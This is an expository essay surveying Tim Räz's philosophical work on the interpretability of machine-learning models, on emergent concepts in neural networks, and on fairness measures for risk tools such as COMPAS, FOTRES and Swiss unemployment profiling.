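MARS breaks up the input space as a tree does and uses straight pieces as a linear model does, but it does not unite the two paradigms. The criterion that selects the final model penalizes extra variables and extra splits separately, and no theory determines how to weigh one penalty against the other, so somebody has to choose how tree-like the model should be.

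People grasp all of these models partly through the form of their representation, a formula or a tree, and partly by looking at plots or reasoning about the pieces. Räz thinks philosophers have neglected form and cites the Königsberg article as one of the few discussions of how much the right representation matters in mathematical explanation.

### Why there is no single score

Räz draws four dimensions from these cases. Interpretability tends to fall as the number of inputs grows, the model gets larger, the effects of single inputs become less linear, and the interactions between inputs become more complex.

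These are hard to reduce to one number. Counting interactions would not work, even though the joint effect of three inputs is hard to plot, because a small tree can combine several inputs and still be easy to follow as a sequence of simple questions. There is also no general answer to whether GAMs, which exclude interactions but allow almost any curve, are easier to grasp than MARS, which allows interactions but restricts the curves. Without a single score, there is no threshold above which a model counts as interpretable.

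Räz wrote in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that the relevant notion of simplicity has no formal characterization. Description length, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes a function, does not seem to supply one. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) compare interpretability to description length in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review for physicists, but they mean this as an analogy. Description length would be a poor measure of interpretability because the program behind a random-number generator is short, yet nobody can foresee its output without running it.

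A model that does better than another on all four dimensions is presumably more interpretable, however one weighs the dimensions. This matters for DNNs, such as the one that classifies handwritten digits, because they do badly on all four.

### Lipton and Krishnan

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton rejects the idea that some kinds of model are simply interpretable. He argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz accepts this and takes it as a reason to treat interpretability as a matter of degree. Lipton also warns that the weights of a linear model can mislead. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz replies that this is a problem for understanding with a model,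 which his paper sets aside. The reply is fair, but it means that a doctor could have full functional interpretability and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is more than one thing, but denies that it is "ill-defined". Their views are closer than this suggests. Lipton was objecting to papers that called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He then proposed more specific notions, such as whether a person could step through all of a model's calculations in a reasonable time, and Räz's case studies continue that work.

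The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Krishnan argues that people mostly want interpretability for other purposes, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and thinks they should pursue those goals directly, because interpretability is only one possible way to reach them.

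On the question of meaning, Räz compares interpretability to mathematical proof. Mathematicians prove different theorems by very different methods, but can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. Likewise, it is clear what we understand about a GAM once we have plotted its curves. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because every proof must meet the same standard (the conclusion must follow from the premises), whereas Räz argues that no common standard covers trees and linear models.

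Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be valuable for its own sake. They also suggest that it may be like money, which is useful for so many purposes that it makes sense to pursue it before deciding what to spend it on. They admit that the argument for intrinsic value is incomplete, since scientists want to understand phenomena worth studying and a model may not be one. The comparison with money would need evidence that interpretability serves most of the goals it is supposed to serve. Some goals require little interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues point out that physicists who want a faster copy of an existing simulation can use a black box, provided they validate its results. Krishnan seems to be right about cases like this.

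Räz's claim that interpretability is well enough defined holds for DNNs only in a weak sense. Räz explains what it means to grasp a GAM or a tree by describing the tools people use to do it. He expects that DNNs will also require some combination of formal analysis and visualization, but says that the existing tools will not carry over straightforwardly. So we can say that a DNN has low interpretability, but not what high interpretability would look like. Räz agrees with Rudin that people should choose interpretable models where these predict equally well, which recent results suggest is often possible for tabular data, though not for images.

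### Asking for an explanation

Räz wrote *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* for a collection edited by Juan Durán and Giorgia Pozzi (Springer, 2026), which also contains Buijsman's *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. The paper classifies the different kinds of explanation by what they explain and what they use to explain it. A saliency map uses a trained model to explain one output. The information bottleneck uses the model and its training to explain the predictor function.

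The common claim that people affected by a decision do not care about a model's inner workings is ambiguous. They may only want an explanation of the output, but the best explanation could still draw on the model and how it learned. Räz warns against narrowing the question too early. Someone who is refused a bank loan could ask what change to the application would have led to approval. That question takes the predictor for granted, but the applicant may have good reason to ask why the bank uses this predictor at all.

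Räz hopes that philosophers can eventually produce a limited list of reasonable questions, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each. Nobody has such a list yet, so Krishnan's complaint about imprecision still partly applies outside the simple models.

### Do networks learn human concepts?

Räz had written about the inner workings of DNNs in an earlier paper. Computer scientists often say that a network trained to recognize animals detects colors and textures in its early layers, then eyes and fur, and finally whole animals. Nobody labels eyes or fur during training, so these concepts would be "emergent". A preprint, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), posed this as a question. The published version, Räz (2023), *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, examines the methods researchers use to try to answer it.

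Räz does not require a network to be conscious to have a concept. The important distinction is between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes connections, for example that cats are animals and usually have fur. Researchers mostly identify concepts through a limited set of examples, and many different meanings can fit the same examples.

In "network dissection", David Bau and colleagues compared the parts of an image that most activate a neuron with objects that a separate program had marked. A network they had trained to classify scenes seemed to have learned the concept of an airplane, which helps it recognize airfields and hangars. But the program can only mark objects on a fixed list, and the network's concept may not be on it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same objection to inferring that a hypothesis is true because it is the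 best available, since all the available ones may be false. Letting people inspect the images does not solve the problem, because Räz suggests that the network might detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. This is a version of what W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference.

"Feature visualization", by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes how to generate an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. This means not having to guess from many examples what the neuron responds to, but the images look natural only if researchers add constraints, which may introduce artifacts. Some images have no clear meaning, and some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

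In TCAV, a method developed by Been Kim and colleagues, users choose a concept and supply examples of it along with random counterexamples. The method finds the direction in a layer's activity that best separates the two sets, then measures how strongly this direction is associated with a predicted class. Users can test almost any concept, but the method detects only concepts that a linear boundary can separate. The examples still don't determine which concept they represent, since a set of airplane pictures may also be a set of pictures of shiny tubes.

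Räz concludes that DNNs seem to learn concepts that nobody labeled, and connections between them, but that these methods cannot reliably identify those concepts. Räz suggests looking for the same concept with several independent methods, and considers feature visualization and TCAV independent enough because only feature visualization generates images by optimization. But both rely on people to match a concept to images, which is the weakness that worries Räz most, so they could produce the same wrong result. Räz also proposes testing the methods on artificial data in which intermediate concepts, such as body parts, are labeled too, which addresses this weakness more directly.

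Räz also doubts that researchers can understand concepts one at a time. As an illustration only, he cites Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues, who used the information bottleneck to explain how languages divide up the colors. When the number of color terms changes, all the boundaries shift. If a network has limited room for concepts, each concept may similarly depend on all the others.

### Features and their meanings

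Much of this research now belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the approach that Kästner and Crook recommend. Many researchers in this field no longer expect each neuron to represent one concept, and look instead for "features" spread across many neurons. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a layer's activity using a few features from a long list. The number of features it finds depends on the researchers' choices, and with a longer list one feature may split into several narrower ones.

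Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this splitting is a problem only if a network has a single true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which level is correct. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the network for a given purpose. Their view extends Räz's pluralism about predictor functions to the network's inner workings.

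They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in its activity, and for what that thing stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two lets us ask what makes a direction stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things, which is the same problem as with the shiny tube.

Researchers have some new ways to approach this problem. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, a 2025 paper on finding spurious behavior in medical networks, assumes that labels are available for the concept behind a suspected bias, which is close to what Räz wanted from artificial data. Researchers also often remove or alter part of a network and watch how its output changes, which Räz's review hardly discusses. If a network stops recognizing hangars when they suppress a direction, it was probably using that direction. The result would be the same whether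 the direction stood for airplanes or for shiny tubes, so they would also need to test the direction on pictures that show one without the other.

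## Fairness measures and risk scores

Someone who fully understands a model can still object that it treats people unfairly. Räz has published on fairness since 2021, and much of this work concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. COMPAS was right about equally often for Black defendants (63 percent) and White defendants (59 percent), but it made different mistakes. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly rated 45 percent of Black defendants as risky, against 23 percent of White defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it missed 28 percent of Black defendants and 48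 percent of White defendants. ProPublica called this racial bias. Northpointe, which then owned COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups because a given score meant about the same risk in each.

### Three measures that conflict

The two sides used different measures of group fairness, which are statistical conditions that compare a predictor's results across social groups. Let R be the prediction, Y the true outcome and A the person's group. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "given".

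- Independence, or statistical parity: R ⊥ A. The tool flags the same share of each group.
- Separation: R ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same outcome, the tool flags the same share of each group, so the error rates are equal.
- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ A | R. Among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend.

ProPublica objected that separation failed, and Northpointe replied that sufficiency held. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. A tool flags 80 percent of the reoffenders and 20 percent of everyone else in both groups, so separation holds. In the first group it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, so 80 percent of the flagged people reoffend. In the second it flags 16 reoffenders and 16 others, so 50 percent of the flagged people reoffend. Sufficiency fails because these percentages differ.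 Independence also fails, because the tool flags 50 people in the first group and 32 in the second.

Adjusting the tool cannot repair this. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders that it wrongly flags is then

f = t · (1 − v)/v · p/(1 − p).

If a tool has the same true positive rate and positive predictive value for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false positive rates must differ too, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that the gaps ProPublica found follow from using a tool without predictive bias on groups with different rates of reoffending. Both sides' numbers were correct, and the remaining question was which measure matters.

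### The case for independence

Independence had few defenders in this debate. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues criticized it in 2012, as did Moritz Hardt and colleagues in 2016. Räz (2021) reexamines their arguments in *Group Fairness* and finds them rather weak.

Dwork and colleagues objected that independence is easy to manipulate. An employer who interviews 10 percent of the applicants from each of two groups satisfies it, even if he chooses the best applicants from one group and the worst from the other. The second group's candidates then do badly, and the employer can cite this to justify later discrimination. Räz replies that people can also manipulate separation and sufficiency. Separation, for instance, requires the employer to interview the same share of qualified applicants from each group, but he can still pick the barely qualified ones from the group he dislikes. The objection therefore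 gives no reason to prefer the other two measures over independence.

Another objection is that independence conflicts with accuracy. If 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of another reoffend, a perfect predictor violates independence but satisfies separation and sufficiency. However, Räz shows that greater accuracy need not bring imperfect predictors closer to separation or sufficiency. If a model errs equally often in both groups and its designers then improve it for only one, it becomes more accurate overall but starts to violate separation.

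Räz points out in favor of independence that the other two measures are "conservative", meaning that a predictor that reproduces the recorded outcomes perfectly will satisfy them, however unjust the history behind those outcomes. If employers discriminate against women, women stay unemployed longer, and a model that predicts this correctly satisfies both measures but violates independence. Independence also needs no record of true outcomes, which is why it is common in practice and in legal frameworks, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026).

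This shows that independence detects something the other measures miss, but not that a decision maker should always enforce it. If an employment office offers extra help to the people it flags, flagging equal shares of men and women could deny help to women who need it because they face discrimination. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) gives two counterexamples to the rule that independence is required exactly when the differences between groups come from injustice or faulty measurement. Räz's own paper ends by discussing how to balance different fairness considerations, rather than choosing independence outright.

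### Fairness by degrees

The impossibility results only concern measures that hold perfectly. Corinna Hertweck, a researcher in Zurich, worked with Räz on whether a predictor can come closer to two of them at once. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measure violations with the same quantity I that appears in the information bottleneck. Independence becomes I(R;A), the information that the prediction carries about the group. Separation becomes I(R;A | Y) and sufficiency I(Y;A | R). Each is zero when the measure holds fully, and a smaller value means a smaller violation. The last two break down into parts:

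I(R;A | Y) = I(R;A) + I(Y;R | A) − I(Y;R)

I(Y;A | R) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;R | A) − I(Y;R)

The term I(Y;R) measures accuracy, and I(Y;R | A), which they call "balance", measures how informative the prediction is once the group is known. The two lines differ only in their first term. For separation, this term is independence, I(R;A), so reducing it should improve both independence and separation. For sufficiency, it is a "legacy" term, the existing link between group and outcome, which changing the predictor cannot affect.

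They tested this on data about 1,000 German credit applicants, 6,167 defendants from ProPublica's collection, and the incomes of 30,162 adults. They trained logistic regression models with an added penalty for violating one fairness measure, and tracked how the other measures changed as they increased the penalty. Penalizing violations of independence also improved separation, and penalizing violations of separation also improved independence. Separation and sufficiency generally did not improve together, although penalizing violations of sufficiency seemed to improve separation in the credit data.

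The joint improvement in independence and separation is less surprising given that a predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies both perfectly, though it is useless. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predictions that carry less information. Hertweck and Räz also leave open what an intermediate degree of fairness means morally.

*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, criticizes researchers for using the COMPAS data as a benchmark without considering the complexities of criminal justice. One difficulty is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If two groups use drugs equally often but the police search one far more, a model can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who breaks the law.

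### Folding the scores

Because group measures are so easy to manipulate, Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the condition that similar people receive similar predictions. Let M be the predictor, d(p, q) the distance between two people p and q in the respects that matter, and D the distance between their predictions. The condition is

D(Mp, Mq) ≤ d(p, q).

For example, if two applicants differ by 3 in ability, their scores may differ by at most 3. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024), Räz proves that people can manipulate this condition too.

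The proof starts from a predictor M that satisfies the condition and is fair in substance. Somebody then applies a further map φ to its scores. If φ never increases the distance between two scores, then

D(φ(Mp), φ(Mq)) ≤ D(Mp, Mq) ≤ d(p, q),

so the altered predictor satisfies the condition as well. Many maps have this property. One can subtract 20 from every score, reverse the whole scale, or give everyone the same low score. The philosopher Will Fleisher had already described uniform shifts and the rejection of every applicant in 2021. Such maps need not discriminate, because they treat everybody alike, so Räz looks for one that can target a group.

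The folding map does this. For two scores a and b, with a below b, it is

φ(x) = x if x < a,
φ(x) = 2a − x if a ≤ x ≤ b,
φ(x) = x − 2(b − a) if x > b.

With a = 60 and b = 70, a score of 50 doesn't change. Scores from 60 to 70 reverse their order, so 62 becomes 58 and 68 becomes 52. Higher scores drop by 20, so 75 becomes 55. The candidates with 62 and 68 stay 6 points apart, while the gap between those with 68 and 75 shrinks from 7 points to 3. No pair can move farther apart, for the same reason that folding a strip of paper cannot increase the distance between two marks on it.

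The candidate who originally scored 62 now ranks above those who scored 68 and 75. If most members of one group scored between 60 and 70, the map ranks that group's weaker candidates above its stronger ones, and an employer who hires from the top will get a poor impression of the group. Individual fairness was supposed to prevent this self-fulfilling prophecy. The map can also exclude the whole group. If the pass mark is 60, everyone who originally scored between 60 and 80 now fails, while people who scored above 80 still pass.

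The attack also hurts people outside the targeted group who scored between 70 and 80. It therefore only makes sense if the groups are unevenly spread over the scores, or if the attacker is willing to harm others in order to harm one group. It also assumes that predictions are numbers on a line and that the distance between two predictions is the difference between them. A check for group fairness would catch some of these manipulations, because they can change the share of each group that passes.

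Defenders of individual fairness can reply that the condition was never meant to work alone. According to Dwork and colleagues, a society decides what counts as fair when it chooses the metric d, and this choice should stay open to discussion and revision. On this view, a bad result would suggest that the metric was badly chosen.

Räz answers that without limits on the metric, the condition may require almost nothing. If the data identify each person uniquely, d is 1 between any two different people, and predictions can differ by at most 1, then every possible predictor satisfies the condition. If d is 0 between all people, everyone must get the same prediction. Räz also considers a less artificial version, in which people with the same probability of the true outcome must get the same prediction. This is the same kind of grouping as in the paper on Salmon. With detailed data the groups are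 usually tiny, so the rule constrains very little.

The folding map is harder to dismiss than the extreme metrics, which a defender could call choices nobody would make. Its proof does not depend on the metric d, so the fold preserves the condition however carefully a society chooses its metric, and it can do harm wherever the metric allows people's scores to differ. Individual fairness permits this because it only limits how differently similar people may be treated and does not require a better candidate to get a better score.

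One remedy is to require a predictor to preserve the order of candidates as well as their distances. This would rule out folding but not a shift that pushes a group below the pass mark, and Räz considers such repairs piecemeal. A more ambitious proposal is "Leibniz fairness", named after Leibniz's best of all possible worlds. With unlimited resources, people would decide the right prediction for every individual, considering merit, group membership and anything else that matters. Nobody could manipulate the result because every prediction would already be settled. But the proposal provides no way to test an existing predictor, and people would have to start again whenever a new person was added, even though predictors are meant to deal with new people. Räz offers it only as an ideal for practical measures to approximate, and it is unclear how to tell whether a measure comes close.

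### FOTRES and the reliability of ratings

In 2022, Räz evaluated FOTRES, a Swiss tool for predicting reoffending that German-speaking cantons require for high-risk offenders. Assessors select from more than 150 characteristics and rate the offender on each one selected, from 0 to 4. The tool then gives a risk level for a specific offense, from "very low" to "very high", but no probability or time frame. Räz also wrote a German-language article on the COMPAS debate that year for a journal of forensic psychiatry.

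Räz adapted the criteria from his climate paper with Jebeile and Lam, added fairness, and used COMPAS as a benchmark without endorsing it. Only one study had tested how well FOTRES predicts reoffending. The study used an earlier version of the tool and covered 109 men from a single prison, all violent or sex offenders. It found acceptable accuracy, but at least three of its authors had helped to develop FOTRES. The sample included no women and no foreigners without permanent residence, although authorities applied the tool to both groups.

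Nobody had tested whether FOTRES is fair to different groups. One could compare how often people in each risk category reoffend, but without predicted probabilities one cannot check whether, for example, 20 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 20 percent reoffend. The company that owns FOTRES keeps the formula secret, as the owner of COMPAS does, so offenders cannot find out how their ratings led to their risk level. The formula may be quite simple, in which case people don't understand FOTRES only because they cannot see the formula.

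Räz also found little evidence on whether two assessors would give the same offender the same ratings. Nobody had published a study of this inter-rater reliability for COMPAS either. In *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset* (2024), Räz therefore simulated a second assessor who makes mistakes, to see whether the same errors affect some groups more than others.

The data covered 6,167 defendants, of whom 2,100 were White. They did not include the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, so Räz trained a logistic regression model as a substitute, using 13 inputs such as age and prior offenses. The simulation then changed up to 30 percent of the values in most of these inputs, at the same rate for both groups, and compared the new predictions with the old ones.

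Which group came out worse depended on the statistic. Cohen's kappa, the usual choice, corrects the observed agreement pₒ for the agreement p꜀ that one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − p꜀)/(1 − p꜀).

By this measure, predictions were mostly less reliable for White defendants, though there was no clear gap when the errors were small. An alternative measure, PABAK (2pₒ − 1), gave lower reliability for non-White defendants.

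This is because kappa depends on how often the model predicts reoffending. Suppose two assessments agree on 90 percent of the people in each of two groups. If both flag 50 percent of the first group, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If both flag 10 percent of the second group, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. PABAK is 0.8 for both groups. The model flagged White defendants less often, so kappa understated the reliability of its predictions for them. Räz recommends reporting both statistics along with the base rates.

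PABAK is easy to interpret here because it rises and falls with the share of predictions that stay the same. The same error rate changed more predictions for non-White defendants. Räz regards reliability as a form of individual fairness, because a person should not get a different prediction when a different assessor fills in the form. But the study used artificial errors and a substitute model, so it did not measure the size of the gap for COMPAS itself.

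The bibliography *Tim Räz* also lists a 2024 preprint on a different subject, *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*. LLM watermarks are hidden patterns that identify text as a language model's output.

### Predicting long-term unemployment

Employment offices in several countries use statistical models to predict which jobseekers will stay unemployed. Switzerland does not, but in its strategy for 2030 it announced a tool for analyzing jobseekers' prospects. In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (2025), Räz tested whether such a tool would have to be a black box.

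The study used about 1.03 million Swiss records from 2014 to 2019, with 57 facts about each jobseeker, such as age, language skills and insured income. The models predicted who would draw benefits in each of the first 12 months. About a fifth of jobseekers did. Each model was trained on one year's records and made predictions for the next, and Räz kept 2019 aside for the final test. Three of the models were black boxes built from many decision trees. The other two were logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM with some interactions between pairs of inputs.

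The table shows how often a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen person who becomes long-term unemployed than for one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | 2015–2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme gradient boosting (black box) | 0.7697–0.7750 | 0.7619 |
| Gradient boosting (black box) | 0.7670–0.7721 | 0.7504 |
| EBM (interpretable) | 0.7607–0.7681 | 0.7593 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.7490–0.7565 | 0.7435 |
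| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.7443–0.7523 | 0.7589 |

The best black box beat the EBM every year, but always by less than 0.01. Räz concludes that Rudin is not quite right to call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, though the loss in accuracy is small. The case for the EBM over logistic regression is weaker. The EBM was clearly ahead in the first four years, but in the final test the difference was 0.0004, and Räz could not explain why logistic regression had caught up. Many countries already use logistic regression, and these results give them little reason to switch.

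The EBM's curve for income also had sudden jumps, which an expert judged to be artifacts. As a result, two people with almost the same income could get noticeably different risks. Räz smoothed the curves, which made the model slightly less accurate but easier to understand and fairer to individuals.

To assess group fairness, Räz compared jobseekers aged 15 to 29, 30 to 44, and 45 to 65. With a single cutoff that caught 80 percent of the people who became long-term unemployed, the false positive rate rose with age. Räz then gave each age group its own cutoff to equalize the rates. They became much more even, but the model now caught only 66 percent of the people who became long-term unemployed. Räz describes this as the expected trade-off between fairness and accuracy. However, the new cutoffs were not set to reach the 80 percent target and flagged fewer people overall, so some of the drop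 may have nothing to do with fairness.

Separate cutoffs also mean that a person of 44 and a person of 45 with the same predicted risk can get different decisions, which is hard to reconcile with treating similar people similarly. Whether a false alarm harms someone depends on how the office responds, for example by offering voluntary help or imposing a compulsory course. Räz did not test the model for fairness by gender or nationality, and calls for randomized trials before anyone relies on such interventions. In one of two earlier Swiss trials of profiling tools, run in 21 employment offices, the tool had no significant effect on whether people found work. In the other, in Fribourg, jobseekers returned to work faster. Caseworkers in both trials disliked the tool.
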